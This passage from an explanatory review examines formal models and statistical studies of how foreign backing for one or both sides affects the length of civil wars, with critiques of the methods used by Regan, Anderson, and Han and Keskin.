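| 4 units | Each side's holding swings between four and seven units |
| 5 units | A single unit in the middle changes hands |

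Levine and Modica call the second and fifth results a "hot peace", meaning a hostile border with occasional skirmishes, and the third and fourth a prolonged war. Middling intervention is the most destructive because it lets each side recover enough to attack but prevents either from being beaten. Their example of prolonged war is Vietnam up to 1973, where the United States supported the South and the Soviet Union supported the North. Their example of early intervention is American support for both Israel and Egypt after the Camp David accords of 1978.

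The model gives a different result when only one side has a backer. If outsiders help that side whenever it is down to three units, it can never be driven out, and because nobody rescues its opponent, a run of successes eventually brings it complete victory. If they wait until it is down to two, the front may stop moving there, because the side has enough help to survive but too little to advance. Levine and Modica add in a footnote that intervention for the stronger side may hasten its victory but cannot create a balance.

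A hot peace does not necessarily kill fewer people. By Levine and Modica's figures, the civil war in Sri Lanka killed about 20 people per 100,000 a year for 26 years, or 520 per 100,000 in all. The fighting that followed the partition of India killed about 250 per 100,000 in a single year. In return for the extra deaths, the weaker side escapes conquest. These comparisons illustrate the argument more than they test it, because Levine and Modica took the data from Wikipedia and classified the wars themselves.

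The model applies only to open country and to rebels who hold territory. Guerrilla wars can last for years without a foreign backer. By Fearon and Laitin's coding, neither side had militarily significant foreign support in Indonesia's war in East Timor from 1975 to 1991 or in India's war against Sikh separatists from 1983 to 1993.

### Choosing when to take sides

In Robert Powell's *Taking Sides in Wars of Attrition* (2017), an outside power chooses whether to join a war, when, and on which side, whereas Levine and Modica's outsiders follow a fixed rule. The two sides fight a war of attrition, in which the one that holds out longer wins the prize. Both suffer losses for as long as the fighting lasts, and neither knows how much the other can bear. The outside power cares who wins, and if it takes a side, it also wants to be on the winning one. The fighting itself may bring it a steady gain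 or loss.

Powell identifies a "boomerang" effect, in which expecting the third party to join one side can make the other side more attractive to it. In a simplified example, sides A and B are each equally likely to be brittle or tough, and everyone expects the third party to join A next month. If B is brittle, it gives up now because it cannot outlast A and the third party together. So if B is still fighting next month, it must be tough, while A may be either. B then looks more likely to win, which gives the third party a reason to join B instead.

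Whether the third party sticks with A depends on how much it cares who wins. Suppose A would beat a tough B with probability 0.55 if the third party joined A, but 0.2 if it joined B. Suppose also that being on the winning side is worth 1 to the third party, and that a victory for A is worth *v* more to it than a victory for B. Joining A is then worth 0.55(1 + *v*), and joining B is worth 0.8 + 0.2*v*. The third party sticks with A only if *v* is above about 0.71.

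A third party with a strong preference for A therefore joins A, as everyone expects. One with a weak preference cannot be predictable. If both sides expected it to join A, it would rather join B. If they expected it to join B, A would quit if it had little staying power, and the third party would then rather join A. In the only consistent outcome, neither side knows which one it will join. Alignments are also unstable, because the side worth joining can change as the war goes on and each side's staying power becomes clearer.

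Powell also notes that this complicates statistical studies, because backers do not choose wars at random and the wars they join may differ from the rest in ways that affect duration. Suppose backers are about to join the government's side in 100 wars. In 60, the rebels foresee this and give up within weeks. In the other 40, tough rebels fight on, the backers join, and the wars last eight years. A data set would show 60 short wars without intervention and 40 long wars with it, even if the backers' troops had shortened all 40. The bias can also run the other way, because a power that mainly wants to be on the winning side may wait until the result is almost certain and then intervene just before an end it did little to bring about.

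### Whether an even fight brings negotiation

The models so far suggest that evening up the sides in a war tends to prolong it, but many diplomats have drawn nearly the opposite lesson. Zartman (2000), in *Ripeness*, argues that parties negotiate seriously only when the moment is ripe. For the moment to be ripe, both must believe that they are in a hurting stalemate, a deadlock that they cannot escape by escalating and that is painful to each, though not necessarily equally. Both must also believe that a negotiated way out is possible and that the other side is willing to look for it.

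Zartman's evidence comes largely from mediators. In November 1989 the FMLN rebels in El Salvador launched the largest offensive of their war and entered the capital. They failed to set off a popular uprising, and the country's elites learned that the army could not protect them. Alvaro de Soto, the United Nations mediator, thought the war became ripe for negotiation at this point. Chester Crocker, the American mediator in southern Africa, gave a similar account of Angola, where battles in 1987 and 1988 between South African forces and the Angolan government's Cuban allies ended in a draw.

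The Angolan case also shows that the effect of a stalemate depends on which parties are caught in it. In Crocker's talks, Angola, Cuba and South Africa negotiated the withdrawal of foreign troops. The two foreign powers were suffering directly from the deadlock. The UNITA rebels did not take part, and their war with the government went on.

An outsider might try to bring about talks by producing a painful deadlock. Zartman cites NATO's bombing of Serb positions in Bosnia in 1995 and the American decision in 1981 to resume arming Morocco during its war with the Polisario movement in Western Sahara. He calls such steps dangerous because they threaten the mediator's neutrality. They may also fail to produce a deadlock. Fearon and Laitin code the Moroccan war as a government victory, helped by American support and by a fall in Algerian support for the rebels.

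In Fearon and Laitin's inequality, the two parts of a "hurting stalemate" have opposite effects. Stalemate raises *q*, which makes power-sharing less attractive, while hurt raises *c*, which makes it more attractive. In the earlier example with *q* at 0.9, the parties fight on when *c* is 1 but try to share power once it reaches 1.4. A believable way out also makes power-sharing more attractive. If losers could expect exile instead of prison, so that *d* fell from 3 to 2, the right side of the inequality would be about 1.9 and the parties would try to share power without any rise in *c*.

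An even fight therefore leads to negotiation only if fighting is costly enough or losing is safe enough, and backers often reduce the cost of fighting. Suppose each side's backer covers 0.3 of the 1 that a period of fighting costs. The left side of the inequality falls to 1.4, and the two sides fight on even when *q* is only 0.5. Such support can produce a stalemate that hurts the backers more than the people who would have to make peace. Zartman cites Stephen Stedman's study of the Rhodesian negotiations, which found that the backers may be the ones who recognise the stalemate.

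Pain can also harden resistance. Zartman accepts that people who see their cause as sacred may treat suffering as proof that they are right. He also accepts his argument's awkward implication that ripening a conflict means escalating the fighting until it is deadlocked, and then further until the deadlock hurts.

Critics have called the theory circular, because a conflict can seem to count as ripe only if talks follow. Zartman replies that researchers can look for ripeness beforehand, in casualty figures and in what leaders say about their prospects. This answers the charge of circularity, but the theory is still hard to test. Under the theory, a stalemate exists if the parties believe it does, however weak the evidence. Ripeness is also treated as necessary but not sufficient for talks, so a painful deadlock without talks does not contradict the theory. Talks without a painful deadlock might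 contradict it, but Zartman allows that some talks are only a pause to rearm, and these are hard to identify at the outset.

Kydd's model of limited humanitarian intervention is a more direct challenge to the policy. In it, the outside power wants to protect civilians but will not do enough to decide the war. If it aids the weaker side to create a balance, the war lasts longer and atrocities increase, for the same reason as with the unconditional aid to rebels described earlier. The alternative is again to penalise atrocities, but this makes war more likely.

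An intervention's effect on total civilian deaths depends on how it changes both the length of the war and the rate of killing. Suppose a government would kill 1,000 civilians a year in a ten-year war, for a total of 10,000. If aid to the rebels doubles the length of the war and the government responds by killing 1,200 a year, the total rises to 24,000. If penalties instead halve the yearly killing but lengthen the war to 14 years, the total falls to 7,000. At that lower rate, the penalties would save lives as long as the war lasted less than 20 years.

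Zartman and Kydd could both be right. A balance between the two sides may prolong a war that would otherwise have ended in the weaker side's defeat, and still eventually lead the parties to talk. We can't tell from the mediators' cases whether creating the balance was worthwhile, because they include wars in which talks began but not what would have happened if one side had been allowed to lose. Zartman's claim is also limited to the opening of negotiations. He expects an agreement to be unstable if it rests only on a painful deadlock, without the parties also finding something attractive in the peace.

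### What the models predict for one-sided and two-sided support

In these models, the effect of one-sided support depends on how strong the recipient already is and how much support it receives. The invented figures below are for a government that would probably beat its rebels if no outsiders intervened.

| Outside support | Government's chance of winning each year | Rebels' chance of winning each year | Average length | Rebels' chance of winning in the end |
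|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 2% | 10 years | 20% |
| Government only | 19% | 1% | 5 years | 5% |
| Rebels only, moderate | 2% | 3% | 20 years | 60% |
| Rebels only, heavy | 1% | 19% | 5 years | 95% |
| Both sides | 2% | 2% | 25 years | 50% |

Support for the stronger side shortens the war. Support for the weaker side lengthens it up to parity and shortens it again beyond that. A study that puts all one-sided interventions together may therefore find an average that describes none of them. In this example, support for the government halves the length of the war, and moderate support for the rebels doubles it. If these two kinds of support are equally common, the average war with one-sided support lasts 12.5 years, a quarter longer than a war without support.

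The prediction is clearer for two-sided support. Wars should last longer, and fewer should end in outright victory in any given year. Levine and Modica's model allows an exception if outsiders step in on both sides so early that the front hardly moves. If Zartman is right that a stalemate hurts both sides, a larger share of wars with two-sided support should end in negotiation. But if backers carry much of the cost, Fearon and Laitin's inequality implies that most of these wars should continue until one backer leaves.

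The way a study records support can also affect its findings. Suppose both sides have foreign backers for 15 years, then one backer withdraws and its client is defeated the next year. In a data set that records only whether a war ever had foreign support, this is a 16-year war with intervention, and nothing shows that the withdrawal ended it. Year-by-year records can separate the effect of support from the effect of its withdrawal.

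These models also treat outside support mostly as added strength. They leave out backers who can block a settlement for their own reasons, and an enemy's uncertainty about how a rebel group will use foreign money.

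## Statistical studies of whether intervention lengthens civil wars

Until about 2000, many scholars and officials saw intervention mainly as a way to manage conflict, so they expected it to shorten civil wars. Four statistical studies published between 2000 and 2004 tested that expectation, and three found the opposite for at least some kinds of intervention. These studies are a main source of the common claim that intervention lengthens civil wars, and newer work on outside support for both sides builds on them. But their results conflict, and the evidence for the best-known one is weaker than its reputation suggests.

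### Regan's 150 conflicts

Regan (2002), *Third-party Interventions and the Duration of Intrastate Conflicts*, is the best known of the four. According to Potter and Scott (2010), *Issues in third-party intervention research and the role of destruction in conflict*, Paul Collier and Nicholas Sambanis, two leading scholars of civil war, treated Regan's work as the gold standard.

Regan counted 150 conflicts between 1945 and 1999, each with at least 200 deaths. Outsiders intervened in 101 of them, 1,036 times in all. The study covers military and economic interventions but not mediation. It divides the conflicts into 13,048 conflict-months and uses a Weibull model to relate interventions to the hazard of termination, which is the rate at which ongoing conflicts end. The model assumes that this rate doesn't switch between rising and falling as a conflict gets older.

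The main result is that about 60 percent of wars with intervention were still going at month 48, compared with about 37 percent of wars without it. If the chance of a war ending in any given month had stayed constant within each group, wars with intervention would last just under eight years on average and wars without it about four.

The model behind this result uses a logarithmic time scale, so a coefficient of *b* multiplies the expected length of a war by *e*<sup>*b*</sup>. In a manuscript version of the paper, the coefficient for military intervention is 11.3, which multiplies expected duration by about 80,000. Taken at face value, this estimate implies that military intervention would extend a one-month war to more than 6,000 years.

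The 11.3 probably arose because almost no war in the data ended in a month with this kind of event. Numbers like this usually appear when no war did. The best-fitting hazard for those months is then zero, but no finite coefficient gives a hazard of exactly zero, so the estimate keeps growing until the program stops.

The model also has a variable for bias towards one side, with a coefficient of −10.9. For a one-sided military intervention, this coefficient and the one for military intervention add up to 0.4, which multiplies expected duration by about 1.5. The factor of 80,000 applies only to military interventions that favoured neither side, and Regan recorded just 50 neutral interventions of any kind.

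Fifty months with a neutral intervention are too few to learn much from. The 150 conflicts had at most 150 endings in 13,048 months, or about one every 87 months. If neutral interventions had no effect, those 50 months would include 0.6 endings on average, and more often than not they would include none. It is therefore unsurprising that no conflict ended in those months, however large the resulting coefficient.

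The remaining result, the factor of 1.5 for one-sided military intervention, is not firm either, because one-sided military support has no significant effect on duration in Regan's second model.

The published abstract contradicts itself if an effective intervention is one that helps to end a war. It states that bias is the only feature of an intervention that "reduces the likelihood that a conflict will end in the next month", then concludes that neutral interventions are less effective than biased ones. The second statement matches the model, because a negative coefficient on a time scale means a shorter war, while the first seems to state the reverse. But even the second depends on the comparison with those 50 neutral interventions.

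Later authors describe the findings of Regan's paper differently. Potter and Scott write that military or economic involvement greatly increases expected duration, but that early support for the government had no significant effect and support for the opposition lengthened wars slightly. Christopher Linebarger and Andrew Enterline, in a chapter of Mason and Mitchell's *What Do We Know about Civil Wars?* (2016), list it among the studies that found biased intervention has no effect.

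The finding also entered public debate in August 2013, when the United States was considering strikes on the Syrian government. The columnist Roger Cohen argued that even a limited attack would hasten the end of Bashar al-Assad's rule, and Appel replied in *Do Interventions Shorten Civil Wars?* (2013) by quoting Regan's abstract. But an American strike would have been one-sided military action. Regan's evidence that such action lengthens wars is weak, and another of the four studies would have supported Cohen.

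### Support for both sides and support for rebels

*Killing Time* (Balch-Lindsay and Enterline, 2000) examined how outside support was divided between the two sides in civil wars from 1820 to 1992. The published version found that wars last longer when outsiders intervene on both sides. Regan's paper describes the result differently because it draws on an earlier draft. Linebarger and Enterline's chapter in Mason and Mitchell confirms the published result and adds that intervention for the government shortens the time until a negotiated settlement, both in this study and in a 2008 follow-up.

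The formal models predict longer wars when both sides receive outside support. Balch-Lindsay and Enterline also reject the idea that backers always want peace, writing that "third parties as strategic actors also have incentives to encourage longer civil wars" (quoted in Potter and Scott).

In *External interventions and the duration of civil wars*, a World Bank working paper from 2000, Elbadawi and Sambanis also found that intervention goes with longer wars, and described this as a departure from earlier studies. They reasoned that outside help lets rebels keep fighting when they would otherwise have to stop. They separated interventions that take a side from multilateral peace operations, which usually begin near the end of a war or after both sides have agreed to a ceasefire. A study that counts peacekeepers who arrive with the ceasefire as an intervention will tend to find that intervention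 shortens wars, even if the peacekeepers did nothing to bring the ceasefire about.

Collier, Hoeffler and Söderbom (2004) studied large-scale civil wars from 1960 to 2000 in *On the Duration of Civil War*. They found, by contrast, that military intervention on the rebels' side shortens a war. The only other changing condition they list as shortening wars is a fall in the prices of the country's commodity exports. According to Linebarger and Enterline, the study found that intervention for the government had no effect. *The Impact of External Support on Intrastate Conflict* suggests that the results differ because a given amount of aid adds more to a rebel group than to a government that already has better resources.

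This result may be consistent with Elbadawi and Sambanis's, because in the formal models moderate support for rebels can lengthen a war that heavy support would shorten. Collier and colleagues measure military intervention, which is usually heavy support. In 1971, for instance, the Indian army joined the war in East Pakistan and defeated the Pakistani forces there in about two weeks. Money and weapons more often allow a rebel group to survive without winning.

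| Study | Goes with longer wars | Goes with shorter wars, or has no effect | How it deals with backers' choice of wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balch-Lindsay and Enterline | Support for both sides | Support for the government brings a settlement sooner | Takes interventions as given |
| Elbadawi and Sambanis | Partial intervention | Peace operations considered separately | Uses predicted instead of actual intervention |
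| Regan | Intervention in general | One-sided military support has no significant effect in the second model | Takes interventions as given |
| Collier and colleagues | None reported | Military intervention for rebels shortens wars; intervention for the government has no effect | An earlier version allows for hidden differences between countries |

### Why the results differ

Regan later attributed many of the contradictions to different data sets, each with its own definitions of civil war and intervention. Regan's 150 conflicts include many small ones, whereas an earlier version of the Collier paper, Collier, Hoeffler and Söderbom (2001), used only 52 wars in its main model. Those wars lasted just over seven years on average, and 31 of them lasted more than four.

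This is about the same as the share of Regan's wars *with* intervention that reached month 48. Large wars may simply last longer than small ones, whether or not outsiders intervene. Elbadawi and Sambanis found that wars with high casualties attract more intervention. A study that mixes large and small conflicts will therefore tend to show longer wars where outsiders intervened, unless it fully accounts for size.

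Results from small samples can also depend on a few wars or on the choice of variables. The 2001 model estimates almost 20 quantities from 52 wars, and its variables were chosen partly by dropping those that were not significant. In this version, inequality had no effect on how long wars lasted, but in the 2004 article, high inequality is one of the main conditions that lengthen them. The finding about help for rebels could be sensitive in the same way.

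The lists also treat simultaneous wars differently. Collier and colleagues count a country as at war for as long as any of its conflicts continues. Ethiopia had up to six civil wars at once in the 1980s. If a foreign army had helped one rebel group there win quickly, the country would still have counted as at war while the other conflicts continued, and the intervention would not appear to have shortened the war.

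The studies also define support differently. Balch-Lindsay and Enterline study direct military intervention, Regan adds economic action, and Collier and colleagues' 2004 result concerns military intervention for rebels. Linebarger and Enterline suggest that sending troops may make a quick victory or settlement less likely, while less intrusive help has a larger effect. This is hard to reconcile with Collier and colleagues' finding that military intervention shortens wars.

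Other variables may also reflect some foreign support. In the 2001 version, a civil war in a neighbouring country cut the hazard of peace by 47 percent and lengthened the expected war by 41 percent. Collier and colleagues suggest that the same rebel group may operate on both sides of a border, or that hostile neighbours may support each other's rebels, as Sudan and Uganda did, but they could not distinguish the two explanations. If a model includes both neighbouring wars and intervention, the variable for neighbouring wars may pick up part of the effect of intervention.

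Studies also differ in whether they treat intervention as an event or as a continuing condition. If Regan's variable marks only the months in which an intervention took place, it can capture only a small direct effect on the length of a war. An intervention that made it impossible for a war to end in one month, after which the chance of its ending returned to normal, would lengthen the war by at most about a month.

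This kind of effect could not produce the whole gap between 37 and 60 percent. Suppose an average war with intervention had all ten of its interventions in the first four years, each in a different month, and could not end in any of those months. If the hazard were constant in the other 38 months, the share of such wars still going at month 48 would rise only from 37 to about 46 percent. The rest of the gap may exist because support continued between the recorded events, because the wars differed from the start, or because the calculation that gave 37 and 60 percent treated intervention as if it lasted the whole four years.

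Recording support as permanent from the first intervention has the opposite fault, since it hides the effect of a backer's withdrawal. Regan and Aydin (2005), in *Diplomacy and Other Forms of Intervention in Civil Wars*, compromised by modelling the effect of each intervention as fading over time.

Finally, the form of the hazard model can affect the estimate. In the 2001 data, the hazard of peace was fairly high in the first two years, lowest in the third and fourth, and then gradually rose again. Collier and colleagues could detect this pattern because their model estimated a separate hazard for each two-year phase. A Weibull model cannot reproduce a fall followed by a rise. If backers tend to arrive in the third and fourth years, the effect such a model estimates for intervention may include the low hazard that wars of that age would have had anyway.

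One-sided interventions may also lengthen some wars and shorten others, as the formal models suggest, and these effects can cancel out in an average. The lack of a significant average effect in Regan's second model therefore does not show that one-sided support made no difference.

### The selection problem

As Powell noted, backers do not choose wars at random. This selection problem is more basic and affects all of these studies, so even a precise estimate from perfect records could be wrong.

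Part of the problem is simply time. A war that ends in a month gives outsiders little chance to join, while a war that lasts ten years gives them many. Imagine backers who have no effect whatever on wars that last five years on average. At any moment, an ongoing war is as likely to end as it is to draw in a backer for the government, and equally likely to draw in one for the rebels, as long as that side has none yet. The results would be as follows:

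| Backers by the end of the war | Share of wars | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| None | One third | 1.7 years |
| One side only | One third | 4.2 years |
| Both sides | One third | 9.2 years |

In a study that sorted these wars by the support they ever received, one backer would appear to more than double a war's length, and rival backers would appear to increase it more than fivefold, even though the backers had no effect on it. Estimates for two-sided support are especially prone to this error because a war has to last long enough for two backers to arrive.

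Month-by-month records such as Regan's solve this part of the problem because researchers can count a war as unsupported until its first backer joins. But the comparison at month 48 may still contain the error if it sorts wars by whether they *ever* had an intervention.

Better records of timing do not help if backers choose wars for reasons that also affect duration. For example, Potter and Scott suggest that the intensity of an ethnic conflict could both attract outsiders and prolong the war. Collier and Sambanis also complained that Regan left out important variables, although Potter and Scott note that Collier and Sambanis did not specify which. Linebarger and Enterline cite research showing that United Nations peacekeepers also tend to go to the most difficult wars.

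A simple calculation shows how much selection it would take to produce Regan's gap. Suppose that wars that look alike in the data are of two kinds. Those that are hard to end have a 67 percent chance of lasting four years, and those that are easier to end have a 20 percent chance, with or without intervention. If 36 percent of the wars without intervention and 85 percent of the wars with it were hard to end, then 37 percent of the wars without intervention and 60 percent of the wars with it would still be going at month 48.

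That would require backers to be very selective. They could be less selective if the hidden difference between wars were larger. Suppose stubborn wars had an 82 percent chance of lasting four years and tractable wars only a 2 percent chance, which means tractable wars would end at about 20 times the rate of stubborn ones. The shares of stubborn wars would then need to be about 44 and 73 percent.

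A difference this large is possible. In the 2001 version, Collier and colleagues allow for hidden differences by assuming that countries come in two unobserved types. They estimate that the hazard of peace is more than 20 times higher in one type than in the other, after accounting for schooling, ethnic composition, forest cover and other measured conditions. The estimate is rough because there are so few wars, but it suggests that standard control variables leave out much of what determines how long a war lasts.

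Allowing for hidden types does not remove the selection problem, because the method assumes that a country's type is unrelated to the measured variables. If intervention is one of those variables and backers seek out wars that would have been long anyway, the assumption is false, and the estimate still attributes some of that length to intervention.

#### Which way the bias runs

In the examples so far, selection makes intervention seem to prolong wars more than it does, but selection can also make it seem to prolong them less. Linebarger and Enterline report that the political scientist Stephen Gent argues that backers care mainly about who wins and intervene where force will make the most difference. Outsiders have little reason to help a government that is already beating weak rebels, so they come in when it is close to defeat. When they back rebels, they choose ones with a real chance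 of winning, because weaker groups would lose even with support.

Gent's argument could account for the pattern that Collier and colleagues found, even if intervention did not shorten the wars. Suppose rebels strong enough to attract foreign troops would have won after five years on average without them, while wars with weaker rebels last ten. If the troops make no difference, wars with intervention for the rebels will still be half as long as the others, and the intervention will appear to have shortened them.

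Selection could hide a real effect of intervention for the government. Suppose a foreign army rescues a government that would have fallen within two years, and the war then lasts ten years, the average length. The intervention has added at least eight years, but a comparison with the average war would show no difference, which would match the finding that intervention for the government has no effect.

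Linebarger and Enterline write that successful rebels usually win in the first few years, and that after about five years neither side has much chance of victory. This supports the example's assumption that strong rebels win quickly, although some of those early victories may have depended on foreign help.

#### Predicting intervention

Elbadawi and Sambanis made the most direct attempt to deal with selection. They first estimated the probability of intervention with a random-effects probit, a model for yes-or-no outcomes that allows for lasting differences between cases. Intervention was more likely in wars with high casualties and when there had already been a war in the previous period, and less likely in ethnic wars. They then used the predicted probability, instead of actual intervention, to explain duration in an ordered probit, a model for outcomes in ranked categories. Wars with a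 higher predicted probability of intervention tended to last longer.

This method is meant to keep only the part of intervention that comes from known causes and discard the part that may reflect the backer's private knowledge of the war. Potter and Scott think this deals effectively with the problem. But it works only if at least one of the variables that predict intervention has no other connection with duration. Economists call such a variable an instrument.

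The predictors that Potter and Scott describe look like poor instruments. Heavy casualties may reflect two strong, determined armies that would fight for years without help. Ethnic divisions probably affect duration directly. In the 2001 version of the Collier paper, the hazard of peace is about eight times higher in a completely homogeneous or completely fragmented society than in one with a few large groups. The presence of war in the previous period is the most doubtful of the three, because a war that continues from one period to the next is by definition longer.

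If the variables used to predict intervention directly affect how long wars last, the method can show an effect where there is none. Suppose backers join 80 percent of bloody wars and 20 percent of others, without changing how long either kind lasts. Bloody wars last ten years and the others five. The predicted chance of intervention is then 60 percentage points higher in bloody wars, which last five years longer. The estimated effect of intervention is therefore more than eight extra years of war (five divided by 0.6).

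Including casualties in the duration model as a separate variable would prevent this particular error, but researchers would then need an instrument other than casualties. A convincing one would change a backer's willingness to intervene for reasons unrelated to the war. An unexpected change of government in the backer's country might qualify, provided the war did not cause it and it did not affect the fighting in other ways.

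Using predicted intervention also changes what the estimate means. A war that outsiders were likely to join counts as having a high level of intervention, even if none joined. If the rebels and the government made similar predictions, part of the estimated effect may come from the expectation of support. This could be an advantage in a study of the total influence of outside powers, but it makes the result less useful to a government deciding whether to send weapons to an ongoing war.

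#### What remains unsolved

None of the four studies uses variation in support that is clearly independent of the wars themselves, so their evidence that support is associated with longer wars is stronger than their evidence that it lengthens them. The association is clearest when both sides receive support, and the models also predict longer wars in that case. However, the error from timing is also largest for two-sided support if a study classifies whole wars by the support they ever had.

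Expectations of intervention create a further gap in the evidence. Even if backers decided at random whether to intervene, the parties might anticipate their decisions, as in Powell's model. Some wars would then end, and others would start, before any troops or supplies arrived.

Even an estimate free of these biases would average together very different backers. David Cunningham's *Blocking Resolution* (2010) found that states that intervene with an independent agenda make wars substantially longer, so a small group of backers may account for much of the lengthening that other studies attribute to intervention in general.

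## Statistical studies of rival backers, their aims and the aid they give

Foreign states that support opposite sides in a civil war usually take care not to fight each other. The political scientist Noel Anderson argues that this caution makes such wars last so long. Anderson (2016) set out the argument in a dissertation, *Competitive intervention and its consequences for civil wars*, then developed it in a 2019 article and the 2025 book *Wars Without End*.

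### Enough help to avoid defeat

A backer can try to win a war by sending more support, but if the other side also has a backer, the extra support may achieve nothing because the rival can match it. The rival may also escalate further, and a few rounds of escalation can lead to a war between the backers themselves. Anderson argues in the dissertation that backers therefore give their side enough to keep it from losing but too little for it to win, and that "not losing" is often more important to them than "winning".

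Backers also observe informal limits. In Syria, American troops and their partners mostly stayed east of the Euphrates and Russian troops west of it, as Anderson explained in an episode of the Irregular Warfare Podcast, *Competitive Intervention, Proxy War, and Military Assistance* (2026). Such limits make a clash between backers less likely, but they also rule out some moves that could end the war.

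An invented example shows how a small risk can produce this restraint. Suppose victory for its side is worth 10 to a backer. Sending more support has a 30 percent chance of bringing victory, a 60 percent chance of being matched by the rival, which wastes 1, and a 10 percent chance of causing a direct clash. If a clash would do 100 in damage to the backer, as it might between nuclear powers, escalation leaves the backer worse off by 7.6 on average. The backer would gain 1.4 on average if the damage were only 10.

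Anderson tested the argument on all civil wars fought between 1975 and 2009, and the book goes back to 1946. The data cover weapons, equipment, training, intelligence, money and bases as well as troops. About 60 percent of the wars involved foreign weapons, but only about 15 percent involved foreign troops. A study that counts only troops, as Balch-Lindsay and Enterline's did, would therefore classify many wars with rival backers as wars without intervention.

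Anderson finds that when both sides have foreign support at the same time, a war is half as likely to end at any given time, which roughly doubles its average length. Anderson reports that this result holds during and after the Cold War, and for both great and lesser powers.

The share of civil wars with two-sided intervention fell from about 40 percent during the Cold War to 20 percent after 1990. The United States and the Soviet Union were on opposite sides in 11 percent of civil wars during the Cold War. According to the Conflict Research Society (2026), which gave the book its annual prize, Anderson believes the decline in two-sided intervention helped to make civil wars shorter and fewer.

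The estimates suggest that the fall in two-sided support helped only modestly. If wars with two-sided support last ten years and all others five, a fall in the two-sided share from 40 to 20 percent reduces the average from seven years to six. If new wars kept starting at the same rate, the number under way would also fall by a seventh. Han and Keskin find a much larger difference between the Cold War and the period after it. Even after they account for opposing backers, Cold War conflicts ended at a rate about 56 percent lower than later ones, so something else probably changed. Anderson's figures stop in 2009, before foreign powers backed both sides in Syria.

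### Lacina's objections

Bethany Lacina, a political scientist who studies ethnic conflict, raised several problems with the book in a review of *Wars Without End* (2025) for *Ethics & International Affairs*. If backers hold back because they fear a rival, a backer without a rival should be able to win quickly, and wars with support for only one side should be the shortest. In the book's own estimates, wars without any intervention end soonest. The difference between these and wars with one-sided support is not statistically significant, but the theory predicts that wars with one-sided support should be clearly shorter.

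Part of the explanation may be that one-sided support shortens some wars and lengthens others, as in the formal models. Anderson could also reply that a backer without a rival still has reason to hold back, because pushing for victory may draw a rival in, as the advance into North Korea drew in China. But then the theory would predict restraint whether a war had one backer or two, and comparing the two kinds of war would no longer test the theory.

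Lacina also doubts how far the case studies generalise. Anderson chose Angola and Afghanistan as hard tests, because backers who were brutal towards local enemies still showed restraint towards each other. In both wars, though, the risk of escalation came from tension between the United States and the Soviet Union, and nuclear powers have unusually strong reasons to be careful. Lacina suggests treating this risk as varying from war to war and testing whether it predicts how backers behave and how long the fighting lasts. In the invented example above, a backer escalates if it would lose less than 24 in a clash and holds back if it would lose more.

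Some wars with foreign backers on both sides end quickly. In the Republic of the Congo in 1997, Angola supported the rebels while France and several states in the region supported the president, and the war ended within months. A theory in which the risk of escalation varies could fit this case if neither side's backers thought a direct clash was likely or would be very damaging.

Anderson's finding for lesser powers partly answers the objection, since it shows that the pattern does not depend on the superpowers. It gives less support to the explanation that fear of escalation prolongs wars. A clash between two states without nuclear weapons would usually be less disastrous, so if that fear were the main cause of long wars, their rivalries should prolong wars less. Other mechanisms may also contribute. According to Han and Keskin's summary, Anderson also argues in the 2019 article that support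 to both sides makes fighting cheaper and keeps each side unsure of the other's resolve. Neither effect requires the backers to fear each other.

The last objection is a version of the selection problem. Anderson checks whether states tend to join wars that have already lasted a long time. Lacina worries that hard-to-measure conditions may both prolong a war and attract backers early. Lacina doubts that statistics can ever fully remove this problem, but notes that the case studies could have examined it and did not.

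### Counting opposing pairs

Most studies record only whether both sides had foreign support. Han and Keskin instead count pairs of states that support opposite sides. If four states support the government and one supports the rebels, there are four pairs. Adding a fifth state to the government's side would make five pairs, while adding a second state to the rebels' side instead would make eight. The count rises most when a new backer joins the side with fewer backers.

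Han and Keskin reason that each backer judges for itself how strong and trustworthy the states on the other side are. When there are more pairs of opposing backers, coalition members are more likely to disagree about whether to accept a deal, and more states might break one by secretly rearming their side. Han and Keskin expect both problems to be worse between rivals, meaning states with a history of hostility or unresolved disputes. Rivals have more reason to mislead each other about how much support they are sending, and less reason to believe each other's promises.

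They test this with a Cox model, which estimates how much each variable multiplies the rate at which wars end, without assuming how that rate changes as a war goes on. The data cover UCDP's internal conflicts from 1975 to 2017, divided into 1,677 conflict-years. Both sides had foreign support in 540 of these years, and in 303 of those at least one pair of opposing backers were rivals. Iraq's war with Kurdish rebels had as many as seven rival pairs. Six states, including Turkey and the Soviet Union, supported the government, while Iran and Syria supported the rebels.

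| Type of support | Coefficient | Change in hazard of termination | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each opposing pair | −0.11 | 10% lower | 17% lower to 3% lower |
| Each opposing pair of rivals | −0.34 | 29% lower | 46% lower to 6% lower |
| Each opposing pair of non-rivals | −0.11 | 10% lower | 19% lower to 1% lower |
| Support for one side only | −0.15 | 14% lower | 32% lower to 9% higher |

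If a war would last five years on average without foreign support, these estimates imply that it would last about seven years with three pairs of opposing backers who are not rivals, and almost fourteen with three pairs who are. Anderson's estimate, which halves the chance of a war ending at any given time, is equivalent to the effect of about two pairs of rivals or six pairs of non-rivals.

One-sided support has no significant effect here, as in Anderson's book. The estimate is too imprecise to show that the effect is small, since the data are compatible with a hazard almost a third lower. It also combines 455 conflict-years in which only the government had support with 266 in which only the rebels did, so opposite effects could offset each other.

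The evidence that opposing pairs matter is stronger than the evidence that rivals are worse than non-rivals. The estimate for rivals is based on fewer pairs and has a wide margin of error. Han and Keskin describe the difference between rivals and non-rivals as significant, but if the errors in the two estimates are independent, the difference is only about 1.5 times its standard error, below the usual threshold for significance of about two.

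Han and Keskin's estimates for opposing pairs of backers are stable when they change the model. When they control for the total number of backers, each pair still lowers the hazard by about 8 percent, compared with 3 percent for each additional backer. Controlling for the United States and Russia being on opposite sides makes little difference, so the US-Russian rivalry does not explain the results. Leaving out wars that lasted ten years or more also barely changes the effect of opposing pairs.

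That last check is useful because a few large coalitions produce very high counts of pairs. In 2014, 50 countries supported the Afghan government and four supported the Taliban, which makes 200 pairs. If each pair cut the hazard by 10 percent, that war would have had less than a billionth of the usual chance of ending, so the hundredth pair cannot matter as much as the first. Many of the 50 were small contributors to an American-led coalition and probably did not judge the Taliban's backers independently, although the theory assumes that they did.

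Han and Keskin also try to allow for hidden differences between countries. The coefficients stay the same to two decimal places, which suggests that they found almost no such differences. This is surprising, because Collier and colleagues found very large ones. Even if the new result is right, it does not answer Lacina's objection, since two wars in the same country can differ in ways that affect both their length and their appeal to backers.

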